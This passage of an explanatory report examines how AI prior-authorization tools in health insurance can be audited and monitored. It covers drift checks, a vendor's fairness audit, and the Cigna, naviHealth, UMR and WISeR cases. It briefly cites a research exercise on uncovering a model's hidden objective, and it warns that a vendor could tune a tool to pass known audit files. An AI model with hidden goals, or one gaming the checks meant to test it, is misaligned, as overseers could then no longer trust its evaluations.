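| Fix the version | The insurer's or vendor's log of model versions, settings and criteria |
| Count errors in a sample | Past inputs and outputs, and the patients' full records |
| Compare groups | The same, with the relevant facts about each patient |
| Repeat a run or change a fact | Permission to submit test files to the model |
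| Find out why the model errs | The model's inner workings, its training data, or the developer's help |
| Check that a repair worked | Permission to test the new version |

Only one of these tasks requires access to the inside of the model, so the state official who told MACPAC that AI could not be audited in the same way as traditional prior authorization was only partly right. An auditor cannot ask the model for its reasons as she could ask a nurse, but she can still judge its decisions, and she can test it far more often than she could test a nurse.

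Access to more than a model's inputs and outputs helps an auditor most with problems she would not think to test for. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. For a coverage tool, the training data might reveal that the developer had treated every past denial as correct. An auditor with only inputs and outputs would see that the tool was strict but might never learn why.

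In practice, insurers may face a more basic obstacle because many buy their tools from vendors. One insurer told the NAIC that it was only beginning to identify which vendor products it needed to audit and whether it could audit them.

### Detecting drift between audits

A tool can change after a clean audit. To detect this, the auditor can run the same set of files through the tool every quarter. If many files get a different answer in October than in July, and answers don't normally vary between repeat runs, the tool has changed. The auditor should not share the files with the vendor, which could adjust the tool to do well on them. When the coverage criteria change, the auditor also has to update the answer recorded as correct for each affected file.

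Monitoring software can watch the live figures in the meantime. A common method is a control chart, which signals when a rate moves more than three standard errors from its usual level. For our tool, with a 15 percent denial rate and 10,000 requests a month, the limit is

3 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 1.1 percentage points.

The chart would signal if the rate of denial recommendations fell below 13.9 percent or rose above 16.1 percent. If a faulty update added 150 wrong denial recommendations a month, the rate would rise to about 16.5 percent, and the chart would probably signal within the first month.

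Suppose the update instead makes the tool approve 150 requests that it used to deny correctly, and propose denial for 150 patients who meet the criteria. The denial rate stays at 15 percent, so the chart gives no signal, although the number of wrongly proposed denials has risen from 300 to 450. Only a reviewer who judges individual cases would notice the increase.

Control charts also detect changes poorly in services with few requests. If only 200 of the monthly requests are for nursing stays, the control limits for that service are about 7.6 percentage points either side of 15 percent. The tool could become much stricter with stroke patients before the chart produced a signal.

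Many insurers also monitor the model's inputs. Several told NAIC that they compare incoming data with the training data, and some have software that alerts the model's owner if its predictions move outside an acceptable range. These checks can detect a change in the patients, for example after the insurer takes on a large employer with older workers, but they will not detect a change in the coverage rules. If the plan relaxes its criteria for nursing stays and nobody updates the model, the inputs and predictions will look the same as before, but more of the proposed denials will be wrong.

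### From a finding to a repair

If the fault that adds 150 wrong recommendations a month starts just after a quarterly audit, the model will make 450 of them before the next one. Between 45 and 360 would become denials, depending on whether the reviewing clinicians catch 90 percent or 20 percent. With a yearly audit, the total could reach 1,800. In either case, more would be added while the panel does its reading.

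At the next audit, the auditor may also fail to recognise the fault as new. If she judges 100 proposed denials each quarter, she would expect to find about 20 wrong ones before the update and 27 after it, but she would have less than a one-in-four chance of finding the increase statistically significant. She would have a better chance of detecting the change if she changed one fact at a time or ran the fixed set of files again, provided the update affected any of those facts or files.

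Rao and colleagues found no agreement on how often to check a deployed AI system, or on whether to check it on a fixed schedule or in response to particular events. Insurance Thought Leadership recommends a regular schedule with extra checks after events such as a model update, a jump in overrides or a rise in complaints. Checking after an update seems clearly right, since the insurer knows when updates happen and can run the test files before the new version handles any patient's request.

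Finding a fault helps patients only if someone acts on it. The insurer can repair the tool or stop using it, test the repaired version, and reopen the decisions that the fault affected. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". One insurer told NAIC that if its monitoring detects drift, it notifies the person responsible for the tool, assesses how serious the change is, and considers retraining the tool. It did not mention reopening earlier decisions.

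Retraining may also never happen. The insurer that counts only employee corrections as errors retrains its model if accuracy falls below a set level. If employees stop correcting a mistake, measured accuracy rises, so the mistake doesn't trigger retraining.

### A vendor's audit of its own tool

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) reports one of the few detailed audits of a prior authorization tool. Its three authors work for Anterior, the company that sells the tool. The tool reads the clinical documents and the insurer's guidelines, then recommends approving the request or escalating it for human review, but never denying it.

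They fixed one version of the tool and compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 real cases under 27 guidelines:

| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and nurse both approved | 2,901 | 40.5% |
| Tool and nurse both escalated | 3,832 | 53.5% |
| Tool approved, nurse escalated | 230 | 3.2% |
| Tool escalated, nurse approved | 203 | 2.8% |

The tool disagreed with the nurses in 6 percent of cases. It escalated 6.5 percent of the 3,104 requests that nurses approved, which would have delayed answers for patients who needed no further review.

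Selvaraj and colleagues mainly wanted to compare groups. They compared error rates rather than approval rates, because approval rates can differ between groups for good medical reasons. Older patients, for example, may meet the criteria for a scan more often. The researchers decided in advance that a difference of up to 5 percentage points in either direction was too small to matter, and they required the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the difference to fall within that range.

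| Groups | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, men | 6,505 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.74 to 0.65 |
| Aged 22–50, aged 51 and over | 6,786 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.69 to 0.71 |
| Lower, higher socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.55 to 2.83 |
| Non-white, white | 920 | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.82 to 3.68 |

The results for sex and age are fairly strong evidence that the tool agrees with nurses about equally often in each group. The evidence on socioeconomic status is weaker, because the researchers inferred it from insurance type. They called the evidence on race inconclusive. The files did not state the patient's race in 87 percent of cases and recorded only 164 patients as non-white. The comparison had only about a 51 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and after adjustment for the guideline and one other characteristic, the interval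 extended beyond the band.

A tolerance of five percentage points is also generous for a tool with a 6 percent error rate. If the tool had been wrong for 5.8 percent of women and 9.3 percent of men, the interval would still have fallen within the band, even though the error rate for men would have been 60 percent higher. A limit on the ratio between the two rates would have been stricter.

The audit used the nurses' decisions as the reference standard. The nurses reviewed each case after the tool had run, but Selvaraj and colleagues do not say whether they could see its recommendation. If they could, automation bias may have made the tool look more accurate than it was. Even if they could not, they worked from the same documents as the tool. When a request left out a crucial fact, both could reach the same wrong answer, and the audit would count the tool's decision as correct. The comparison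 between groups has the same limitation. If the nurses and the tool were too strict with one group to the same degree, the measured error rate for that group would look normal.

The audit could not count wrongful denials, because both the tool and the nurses could only approve a case or pass it on. Any denial came later, from someone whose decisions the audit did not cover. The audit also could not rule out a fault confined to one guideline, since half the guidelines had 99 cases or fewer. The researchers call for routine, independent audits.

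### What insurers and states actually test

Most insurers say that they test their AI. Of the 84 that answered the relevant questions from NAIC:

| Practice | Insurers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Document the accuracy of model outcomes | 69 | 82% |
| Test for drift | 64 | 76% |
| Test outcomes for bias | 63 | 75% |
| Conduct audits of their models | 59 | 70% |

These figures cover all the insurers' AI, including tools for marketing and fraud detection, so an insurer could answer yes to every question without auditing any tool it uses for coverage decisions. "Audit" also meant different things to different insurers. Some described regular checks of performance, bias and drift. One said it audited each model once at the start and planned to add periodic audits in 2025, another said its committee audited models "as needed", and a third said it had no audits specific to AI. None of the audits they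 described had independent clinicians reread denied cases with the full record.

Several insurers wrote only that they follow an industry standard approach. A regulator can learn very little from that, because it is doubtful that such a standard exists. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. A lack of trusted standards for monitoring was a recurring complaint. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies to check their own compliance. The report deals mainly with generative AI, but the difficulties it describes, such as the lack of known right answers and agreed thresholds, apply just as much to a model that predicts discharge dates.

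The number of tools is another obstacle. Mello and colleagues cite one large insurer with 1,000 uses of AI and consider meaningful oversight unrealistic at that scale. That may be too pessimistic for coverage decisions, which probably account for a small share of those uses. An insurer could audit the tools used in coverage decisions thoroughly and give its marketing tools less attention.

State Medicaid programmes do even less. Nobody MACPAC interviewed reported routinely using the existing reviews of Medicaid plans to check on automation, or using measures specific to automated tools. Some states said they lacked the time and resources to develop such oversight. The denial rates states receive have the same weakness as the control chart.

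Outside auditors could supply some of the missing expertise. In slides published by NAIC (2024), the research organisation NORC and the Leukemia & Lymphoma Society recommended that specialists in testing AI conduct regular audits for state regulators. By March 2026, according to Insurance Thought Leadership, 12 states were piloting NAIC's tool for evaluating insurers' AI. Until such audits are routine, patients may have to rely on luck and persistence. For instance, a patients' advocate discovered the coding error in one state's prior authorization algorithm.

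## What happened where clinicians had to approve the denials?

Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?* reports that every health plan that answered an industry survey in 2025 said it does not use AI or algorithms to deny care on clinical grounds without a clinician's review. Outsiders have rarely been able to see what such a review involves. Journalists exposed the practices at Cigna and naviHealth. Federal investigators looked into UMR, which runs health plans for employers and allegedly denied claims without individual review. Medicare's WISeR pilot came under scrutiny much sooner, partly because it is a government programme and people can sue for its records.

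### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, is a rules-based program that checks the codes on a doctor's bill against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna covers each test or treatment. If the codes match the list, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the program proposes a denial, which a Cigna physician has to sign. By then the patient has already had the test or treatment, so a denial leaves someone other than Cigna with the bill.

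ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's physicians signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending three minutes on each claim would have taken 15,000 hours, which is more than 40 doctors working full time for the two months. A proper review would therefore have been expensive, and Cigna might not have considered it worth the money for a test that costs a few hundred dollars.

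Cigna has replied that PxDx is a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also says the tool cannot deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. Cigna is partly right, since many mismatches are probably clerical errors that a doctor's office can fix by resubmitting the bill. But Cigna doesn't address whether the physicians exercised any judgment, which is the reason for requiring their signatures.

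Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to the six named plaintiffs, but allowed them to amend those claims. He found that none of the six had alleged enough facts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Even if a patient can show that nobody read his file, he may still struggle to show that his claim met the criteria.

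One plaintiff left the case in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) with Cigna, and two remain. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and the plaintiffs' lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The filing does not describe what the evidence contains. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask in late October to represent everyone PxDx affected, and that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses and documents.

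If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna had physicians' signatures but no real human-in-the-loop review.

An audit might have found this sooner, depending on what the auditor examined. An auditor who tested only the program would probably have found that it matched codes to Cigna's list correctly. Comparing a hundred denied claims with the patients' charts would have shown how often a code misrepresents the reason for a test. The quickest test, which requires no medical knowledge, would have been to check how long each physician spent on each claim. Cigna's own records reportedly contained those times, so the company had the data it needed, but it would also have had to regard 1.2 seconds per claim as a problem.

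### naviHealth's nH Predict

The day 17 forecast for our stroke patient resembles those of nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, how well he is likely to recover and what help he will need at home, based on similar patients. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans. naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Humana was also a naviHealth client, and patients filed a similar suit against Humana in Kentucky in December 2023.

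The fullest official account of the human review is in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which relies on sworn statements from two witnesses. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, deal with patients and facilities and may approve care but not deny it. If coordinators cannot tell whether more days are necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks. UnitedHealth says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict, and that nobody uses the tool's reports to deny care.

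UnitedHealth does acknowledge one use of the forecast, which is to help coordinators set the dates on which they will collect a patient's records and decide whether to continue his stay, although the company says that the coordinators make the final choice of date. So the forecast can influence when a patient's coverage is reviewed, even if the physician who rules on it never sees the forecast. If the stroke patient's forecast had been day 24, the coordinator might not have reopened his case in the third week.

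The dispute is mainly about how free staff were to depart from the forecast. In November 2023, the news site STAT reported that naviHealth's managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. For a forecast of 17 days, 1 percent is about four hours. A target for the average stay would leave more room than a target for each patient, but a coordinator who let one patient stay longer would then have a reason to cut another's stay short.

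Eight patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota. In *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), they allege that the company disciplined or fired employees who deviated from nH Predict. They also describe stays that UnitedHealthcare stopped covering after 8 to 19 days. One man, Frank Perry, allegedly lost coverage in four admissions, after about 19, 10, 12 and 14 days. These figures alone don't prove much, because many patients recover within two weeks. The allegation about discipline matters more. Under the rules UnitedHealth describes, a coordinator cannot deny care, but if she fears for her job, she can refer a case to a physician that she would otherwise have approved. The physician then depends partly on the records she has collected.

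### Did the software raise UnitedHealthcare's denial rate?

An October 2024 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of prior authorization requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The plaintiffs measure the increase from 2019, when the rate was 8.7 percent. From either year, the rate more than doubled while naviHealth was managing the reviews. In its *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited the increase as a reason to let the plaintiffs see older documents. The court was deciding which documents were relevant, and did not find that the tool caused the increase.

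The software may not have caused the increase, because naviHealth also brought its own staff, training and procedures, any of which could have made reviews stricter. The pandemic disrupted hospital admissions and insurers' review rules in 2020, so that year may be a poor baseline. The rate rose by 2.2 percentage points between 2019 and 2020, naviHealth's first full year with UnitedHealthcare, and by another 11.8 points over the next two years. If the software was responsible, the staff probably came to use it differently after it was already in place.

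The Senate's figure may also measure the wrong decisions, because it counts requests made before admission, while most of the plaintiffs lost coverage partway through a stay. UnitedHealth says its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorization. It also says coordinators have not used the tool in those reviews since May 2023, which suggests they used it before then. The Senate's figure includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where the company says it does not use the tool.

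A better test would compare nursing facilities with the places where nobody used nH Predict. If the tool caused the increase, denials should have risen more in nursing facilities. The subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019, which fits the plaintiffs' theory, although a rate that starts very low can multiply quickly. A proper comparison would cover the same kinds of patients and the same years in each type of facility. The plaintiffs asked for documents about the other two types, which would be useful for comparison because the company did not use the tool there, but the court refused the request for that same reason.

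Even if the software caused a rise in denials, that would not show that the extra denials were wrong, because some of the earlier approvals may have been too generous.

### What the nH Predict lawsuit can settle

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law preempts them. He kept the claims for breach of contract, which depend on whether the company kept a promise in its plan documents. UnitedHealthcare had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. A jury could decide that it broke this promise without deciding whether any patient needed more care.

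The order of March 2026 gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted. UnitedHealth must produce:

- policies on nursing facility stays since January 2017, more than two years before it began using the tool
- documents on nH Predict's development goals, including whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions
- projected savings on post-acute care from buying naviHealth
- performance reviews, pay and disciplinary records of coordinators and medical directors
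- its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the names of the board's members

The company does not have to hand over the tool's source code, rules or data, so the plaintiffs will not see how the model works. They may not need to, because if coordinators' pay or discipline depended on matching the forecast, the personnel records should show it.

Becker's Payer Issues adds that UnitedHealth must identify the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class. If independent clinicians judged 300 randomly chosen denials and found a fifth of them wrong, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way. Such a study would reveal more about the tool than anything now public, but the plaintiffs don't need one to prove their contract claims and may not need one to establish damages. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026),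 filed in August, they measure their loss mainly by how much they overpaid for insurance that lacked the promised review. UnitedHealth wants to add the defence that federal regulators had reviewed its prices, which can bar customers from suing over them. The plaintiffs say it raised this defence too late.

Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31 to ask to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, more than four years after they sued.

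If the allegations are true, the main fault was in choosing which patients to refer for physician review and when. A rule that only a physician may deny care does not govern that choice. UnitedHealth had an AI Review Board, so periodic review existed in some form, but the public does not know what the board examined. An audit that only compared forecasts with discharge dates would have revealed little if staff kept to the forecasts. The company could have learned much more by hiding the forecast from a random half of its coordinators. If the patients of those coordinators stayed longer and had just as much need for daily therapy, the forecast was cutting stays short.

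### UMR and the Labor Department

UMR, another UnitedHealth subsidiary, administers self-funded employer plans. In July 2023 the Department of Labor sued it in Wisconsin over two kinds of medical claims. The alleged faults involved fixed procedures rather than a predictive model.

UMR used two lists of diagnoses for emergency room visits. According to Healthcare Dive, it allegedly denied any claim with a diagnosis outside those lists without further review. Federal law applies a "prudent layperson" standard, under which a visit counts as an emergency if an ordinary, sensible person with the patient's symptoms would have thought it was one. A man with crushing chest pain meets that standard even if the cause turns out to be acid reflux, but a rule based only on his final diagnosis code would wrongly classify his visit as a non-emergency.

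The other allegation, in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Complaint* (2023), is that UMR "applied no standard and simply denied all claims" for urinary drug screening. The plans required it to decide whether each test was medically necessary. Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealth to pay $20M to settle emergency claims lawsuit from Labor Department* dates the blanket denials from August 2015 to August 2018, after which UMR began paying for some tests done in an emergency. In 2019, UMR allegedly changed the stated reason for its denials from lack of medical necessity to a need for more records.

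That change of wording would matter under the state laws that require a clinician only for medical-necessity denials, although those laws probably would not apply to UMR's plans. A request for records looks administrative, so a company could automatically send one to every patient and leave the claims unpaid without triggering the requirement.

UMR agreed to settle in February 2025. It will pay at least $20.25 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Settles With Labor Department for $20 Million* (2025). Patients receive $68.85 for each covered drug screening claim, and up to $103.27 more with proper documentation. UMR must also reprocess covered emergency room claims and pay a penalty of 10 percent of the total payments. The *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) says the Labor Department's case concerned breaches of fiduciary duty under ERISA. The government enforced that duty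 against the company that processed the claims rather than the employers.

The penalty is a weak deterrent. An administrator that saves money through improper denials and, if caught, repays it with 10 percent on top still gains money on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 91 percent (1 ÷ 1.1). This calculation leaves out legal costs and damage to the administrator's reputation, which may well be larger than the penalty.

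If the department's account is right, both checks were missing for the disputed claims. A clinician who read the files would have approved at least some of the drug tests. An audit would have been even more likely to catch the fault, because with a denial rate of 100 percent, even a sample of ten claims would have looked suspicious. Monitoring for changes in the denial rate would have missed it, because the rate stayed the same for three years. The case also shows that a company can deny claims in bulk without an opaque model.

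### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare's WISeR program began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Patients in traditional Medicare in those states need advance approval for 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections for back pain, according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). In each state, one technology company handles the requests and may use AI. A human clinician must review every denial.

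The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* explains that CMS pays each company a percentage of the dollar value of denied requests, after doctors have had the chance to resubmit them. The clinicians who review denials therefore work for a company that earns more when they agree with a proposed denial. Hanson notes that Medicare's regular contractors receive only the cost of their reviews.

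Losing the payment when a patient wins an appeal is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose a company earns $50 from refusing a procedure, and patients successfully appeal one wrongful refusal in ten. Each wrongful refusal still brings in $45 on average. If CMS audited 2 percent of refusals, it would have to charge the company more than $2,250 for each wrongful refusal it found to make them unprofitable. These numbers are invented, but they show that audits matter far more than the appeals rule if few patients appeal. CMS can also reduce payments for late decisions, demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

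CMS began using these powers quickly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the pilot's records in March and has since released many of them. They include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson reports the main complaints and the replies:

| Company and state | CMS's complaint | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of three | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
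| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed a rushed start and technical faults, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None among the released letters |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None among the released letters |

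Most of these are failures of administration. Clinical review of denials does not help a patient whose request sits in a queue or whose approval nobody sends. Tahir describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer, Bill Curry, who spent ten hours on the road for one back injection because he learned at the clinic that he now needed approval. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that a billing mismatch in Arizona led Medicare to refuse payment to doctors who already had authorization. EFF's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) goes further and says that the records show reports of harm to patients. The letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

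### How often WISeR's contractors say no

In Texas, the contractor initially approved 62 percent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 percent after human review. These figures come from a Washington Post analysis that EFF cited in its lawsuit, as summarised by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). If the same requests make up both figures, reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the first stage had not, or 58 percent. That would be a very high override rate, and good evidence that the Texas reviewers were not simply signing off on the software's output. It would be weaker evidence of a problem with the software, because a tool that can only approve a request or pass it on will pass on many that deserve approval. The 16 percent of requests still not approved after human review may include both correct and wrongful denials.

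EFF compares WISeR's 84 percent approval rate with the 92 percent rate in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is unfair to WISeR because it covers only services that CMS already suspects are overused, while the Medicare Advantage figure includes all kinds of care.

By contrast, EFF found that Virtix, the contractor in Washington, denied more requests than it approved in the pilot's first three months, and that two of the companies together denied more than 20,000. Doctors in the two states may request different procedures or document them differently, and some of Virtix's refusals may have been for missing paperwork. Still, both contractors are supposed to apply Medicare's coverage rules, so approval rates of below 50 percent in one state and 84 percent in the other raise the question of whether they apply those rules consistently. CMS could test this by sending the same hundred files to all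 six companies.

It isn't clear who makes the final decisions in WISeR. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in May that the notice launching WISeR effectively transfers decision-making authority for some claims to the companies. But an engineer told the publication Think Global Health that CMS employees make the final determinations and that the technology plays little or no role. In *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, the head of Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, also suggests that CMS has authority over denials. If the engineer is right, some of the figures on WISeR reflect the judgment of government staff more than that of AI. Holding a reviewer responsible for a wrongful denial would also require finding out whether the reviewer works for CMS or a contractor.

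The pilot also changed care that never reached a reviewer. Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared patients in the six states with patients elsewhere, using health records from 2024 to June 2026. According to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), patients in the pilot states received steroid injections for back pain 15 percent less often than expected. Use of the other targeted services fell by nearly 20 percent. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed, as one would expect if doctors were learning the new system. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some patients probably received a denial, but other patients' doctors may never have submitted a request, and neither a review of each denial nor an audit of past decisions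 would include those patients.

Oversight worked faster in WISeR than in the other three cases, at least for delays. CMS wrote to Genzeon about its backlog on February 6, about five weeks after the launch. Delays are easier to detect than wrongful denials, which take a clinician and a full record to identify. EFF obtained a CMS guide that describes audits and quality measures for the companies. But in June, House members were still asking when CMS would release its audits, according to Healthcare Dive. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), also requests approval figures, appeal rates and overturn rates.

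Congress may end the pilot before those answers are known. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee approved a bill to cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. The stopgap spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on December 11, and the next spending bill could end the pilot. If Congress doesn't end it, WISeR will run until the end of 2031, and CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services.

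## Do the data show that denials are accurate and consistent?

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of wrongful denials with and without AI. Mello and colleagues reported in January that they had found no such comparison, and nobody seems to have published one since. They also wanted to know how long people spend on the files they deny, which Becker's quotes them as calling "information that insurers have not shared".

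An insurer could run its own comparison of denials made with and without an AI tool. It would randomly assign incoming requests to reviewers who use the tool or reviewers who don't, then have outside clinicians judge a sample of each group's denials without knowing which group they came from. Comparing denial rates before and after an insurer adopts a tool gives much weaker evidence, because other things change at the same time, as they did when naviHealth took over UnitedHealthcare's reviews.

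The closest published comparison is in *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience*, which describes a tool that helped radiation oncologists submit requests to insurers. Insurers initially denied 7.6 percent of 4,148 earlier requests and 2.6 percent of the 2,403 that doctors submitted with the tool. The doctors' use of the major types of treatment did not change significantly. If the tool caused the drop, about two thirds of the earlier denials came from the way offices presented their requests rather than from the treatment. However, insurers may also have relaxed their rules between the two periods.

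The rest of the evidence covers denials in general, whether or not AI took part.

### What appeals show

In Medicare Advantage, insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

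It is tempting to conclude that four denials in five are wrong. But the 80.7 percent applies only to a small group:

| What happened to the denial | Share of all denials | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 9.3% | 380,000 |
| Appealed and upheld | 2.2% | 91,000 |
| Never appealed | 88.5% | 3.6 million |

If every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld denial was correct, then between 9.3 and 97.8 percent of all denials were wrong. The true figure depends almost entirely on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. The overall share would be 18 percent if a tenth of them were wrong and 54 percent if half were.

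Appealed denials are probably wrong more often than other denials, because a doctor with strong evidence has more reason to appeal, and some hospitals use software to pick the cases they are likely to win. But many people don't appeal because of obstacles unrelated to the merits, such as a confusing letter or an overworked office. KFF reports that the share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6 percent at Kaiser to 19.9 percent at CVS Health, and the strength of the cases probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

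Even the lower limit of 9.3 percent is uncertain, because an insurer may reverse a denial after receiving documents missing from the original request. Such a denial was still wrongful if the patient met the criteria all along, but a more careful review of the original file would not have prevented it.

Other reversals may be tactical. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's star rating, Medicare's public score for quality. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may prefer to concede the ones they get. The insurer also judges the first appeal itself and can repeat its mistake, so the upper limit on the number of wrong denials is uncertain too.

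### The inspector general's re-review

A random sample of denials avoids the bias in appeals data, which include only the denials that someone contested. The clearest independent audit using such a sample is *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). It covers denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019.

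The inspectors sampled 250 denials of prior authorization and 250 denials of payment. After they removed ineligible cases, 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials remained, according to Mondaq. Medical coding specialists checked every file against the coverage rules the insurer had cited. A physician also read the 162 files that required a judgment of medical necessity. If she thought the care was necessary, or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three physicians discussed the case until they agreed.

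The inspectors estimated that 13 percent of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. For a simple random sample of 247, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 4 percentage points. The inspectors projected 1,631 such denials in that week, or nearly 85,000 over a year at the same pace. Among denied payment requests, 18 percent should have been approved.

In 2019, the year the audit covers, patients and doctors appealed 7.5 percent of denials, and insurers reversed more than 80 percent of those, so known reversals made up at least 6 percent of all denials. The audit's estimated error rate is about twice that. Treating the overturn rate on appeal as the error rate for all denials would therefore overstate the problem about sixfold.

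The 13 percent figure may understate wrongful denials. If the first physician agreed with the insurer and had no doubts, no panel reviewed the case, so any mistakes she made in the insurer's favour went uncorrected. The reviewers also knew that the insurer had refused every request in the sample, and they relied on records from the insurers, which may have been incomplete.

However, HHS OIG could not tell whether all of these denials broke the rules. Insurers could add their own clinical criteria if these were no more restrictive than Medicare's, but CMS had not clearly explained what counted as more restrictive. CMS has since tightened the rules, so the estimate may not reflect current practice.

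According to ThinkAdvisor (2022), the trade group America's Health Insurance Plans called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018. That rate is relevant to requests overall, but it does not contradict the report's finding about denials. If insurers deny 5 percent of requests and 13 percent of those denials are wrong, they wrongly deny about one request in 150.

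In one case, an insurer refused an MRI scan of an injured hand because the patient had not first had an X-ray, although Medicare had no such requirement. Another insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who had received a cane within the past five years. A third asked for records of a patient's earlier Botox treatment that were already in the file. In a payment denial, an insurer's system picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist and treated him as out of network. The insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other requests.

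These denials came a month before naviHealth began managing care for UnitedHealthcare and three years before the batch denials reported at Cigna. Repeating the audit on this year's denials would therefore help show, though imperfectly, whether accuracy has changed as insurers have adopted more AI. CMS already examines some denied files in its annual plan audits, but HHS OIG noted that CMS does not calculate a rate of inappropriate denials.

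### The inspector general's 2026 reports

In June 2026 the inspector general published new figures on care after a hospital stay, though these compare rates of denial and reversal rather than judging files afresh. They cover requests from June 2024 at 19 companies, which together had about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed (2026). The figures on nursing facilities come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Those on the other two settings come from HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* and from KFF. The last column multiplies the two before it:

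| Setting | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Reversed, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
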